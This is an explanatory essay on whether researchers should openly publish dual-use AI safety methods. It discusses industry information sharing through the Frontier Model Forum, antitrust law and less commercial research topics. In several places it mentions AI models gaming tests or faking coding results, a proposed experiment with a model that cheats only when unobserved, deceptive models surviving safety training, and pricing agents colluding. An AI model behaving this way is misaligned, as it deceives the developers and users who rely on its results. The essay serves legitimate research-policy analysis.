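Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider sharing some "dual-use" findings only with people who work directly on safeguards for powerful AI systems. Such findings could both reduce large-scale risks and speed up progress towards dangerous capabilities. They concede that restricted sharing goes against scientific openness, makes a finding harder to check and build on, and will often be inappropriate.

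Methods shared for safety are also hard to keep out of commercial use. A frontier company's safeguards team might receive a fix for test-gaming on the understanding that it is for safety, but the company's product team would have good reason to want it too. Once the company trains with the fix, its next model is both safer and more useful, and nobody can separate the two effects.

Some people in forum discussions go much further and argue that nearly all ideas about AI should stay among trusted alignment researchers. They reason that far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe, so a published idea will mostly help capabilities. They also think alignment requires more sequential steps, so adding people can't help it catch up quickly. On this view, even a slightly greater benefit to capabilities than to alignment is a reason not to publish.

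One reply used the same imbalance to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose there are ten times as many capability researchers as equally able safety researchers. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capability progress would speed up by at most about 10%. If they instead stopped publishing and this slowed their work by half, safety progress would fall by 50%. These are rough guesses, but they make a general ban on publishing look more harmful than helpful.

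The calculation is less reassuring for commercially useful methods, which aren't typical of safety research. RLHF, for example, had a much larger effect on AI products than you'd expect from the number of people working on it. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for a few unusually useful methods than for the field as a whole, although those are also the methods companies are most likely to find on their own.

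### What secrecy costs

In the same discussions, several people argued that ideas are common and that the hard part is knowing which ones work. A researcher who tells only a few friends about a method gets less criticism and may keep believing in it even if it fails. This argument also helps explain why publication spreads methods. A lagging developer with a hundred possible fixes for test-gaming benefits most from good evidence about which one to try, and other scientists need the same evidence to check the work.

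Outside researchers would also struggle to keep secrets. They work for different institutions, and a group large enough to make real progress is probably too large to trust completely. Someone proposed a forum that would record who read each sensitive post and raise an alert if anyone read too many, but someone else pointed out that a leaker could take screenshots. Such a system would hurt new researchers most, since they need published work to show what they can do. A more practical suggestion was for small research groups to share results internally, discuss the side effects and then release the work in stages, as some alignment organisations already do.

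If researchers share a method only with selected companies, they also favour the companies that are already ahead. In the example, private sharing gives the frontier rival a five-month head start and the lagging developer nothing. A researcher might want that if the leaders are more careful and need time to make their own systems safe. But a publicly funded university would find it hard to explain why only the richest companies get the results.

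Withholding a method also leaves the lagging developer's models less safe. If the method is shared privately instead of released in full, that developer's customers wait eight months longer for a coding model that doesn't fake its results.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The main private channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. It covers three subjects:

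- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards
- threats from people who try to break into models or tamper with them
- dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Training methods are not on the list. A member could perhaps report test-gaming as a weakness, since the agreement includes flaws that compromise a model's intended functionality, but it's less clear that they could share the fix. Members do seem to share some fixes. In a February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged "enhanced safety protocols" as well as collections of jailbreaks.

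The agreement also requires members to use the information only for safety or security. Permitted uses include safety research and creating training data that closes a known safety gap, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This restriction suits a jailbreak report better than a fix for test-gaming, because the fix would improve a company's product whatever the company's reason for using it.

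The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at its member companies, but has published few details that would let outsiders judge this. It plans to bring in other frontier companies and is exploring how to share information with governments.

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon trails the frontier by months, so a lagging developer can benefit from the Forum if it is a member, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are not. The Forum may even make it harder for some of these non-members to catch up. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese developers.

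An academic with a new training method can't simply submit it to this exchange, which so far has operated only among members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body may not help either, because a standard can require that models not cheat on tests without telling developers how to prevent it.

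### Antitrust law

American competition law gives companies another reason to be careful. The Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) lists exchanging alignment methods among the kinds of cooperation that could make AI safer. Felstead argues that companies may avoid even legal cooperation because they are unsure what the law allows.

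That uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, but only models already public. Felstead suggests that they may have limited the tests this way because they feared regulators. Felstead's proposed remedies include new guidelines and an exemption modelled on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyberattacks.

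Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the FTC, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, which gave Felstead some hope of new ones. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

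This dispute is mainly about agreements to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for coordinated slowdowns but thought official guidance would help.

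Sharing a safety method should be easier to defend under antitrust law because it doesn't require anyone to produce less. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Open publication by a university or nonprofit probably avoids the antitrust problem altogether, because every company can read the paper and adopt the fix without making an agreement with its competitors.

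### Choosing a less commercial topic

Researchers can avoid much of this dilemma by working on problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues named three areas in which frontier companies had published little and seemed unlikely to become much more interested:

- **Model organisms of misalignment**, or deliberately misbehaving models, do little to improve products. Studying them may also alarm the public, encourage regulation or make a company easier to sue, because it shows that the company knew about a danger.
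- **Multi-agent safety** deals with what happens when AI systems interact. Pricing programs might collude against customers, for example, or self-driving cars might fail to cooperate and crash.
- **Safety by design** looks for kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe than today's models. It is a long-term bet, and the resulting systems may at first be less capable.

The count behind this list ended in July 2024, so it can't show whether the three areas are still neglected. Model organisms may no longer be, since a participant in a later forum debate named them among the subjects on which companies mostly publish. Multi-agent safety has probably gained commercial value as companies have begun to use teams of AI agents, because agents that work badly together waste their owner's money. Safety by design still looks the least attractive to companies, though a British government agency was already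 backing one branch of it with £59 million in 2024. A researcher choosing a topic now should look at what companies have published recently and, if possible, ask their staff about current work.

The researcher with the test-gaming fix could use the same skills on a less commercial question. They could train a small model to cheat only when its input suggests that nobody is checking, and then test whether the popular fixes remove the cheating or just hide it. Delaney and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Publishing such a result in full would do much less to help a lagging developer sell a better product, and it would give every developer a reason not to trust a fix too much.

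Companies may ignore less commercial work. This is less of a problem for research that reveals a danger, because regulators and other scientists can use it even if no company does.

Guest and colleagues also don't think funders should support only the topics that reduce risk the most relative to the usefulness they add. Experts disagree about which topics those are, and some of Guest and colleagues' reviewers disputed their examples. Other funders may also have taken the best opportunities already. Guest and colleagues recommend that applicants explain in detail how a project would reduce risk, and that critics then look for flaws in the explanation. An applicant who wants to build a better fix for test-gaming would have to say what it adds to the fixes that companies will pay for anyway.
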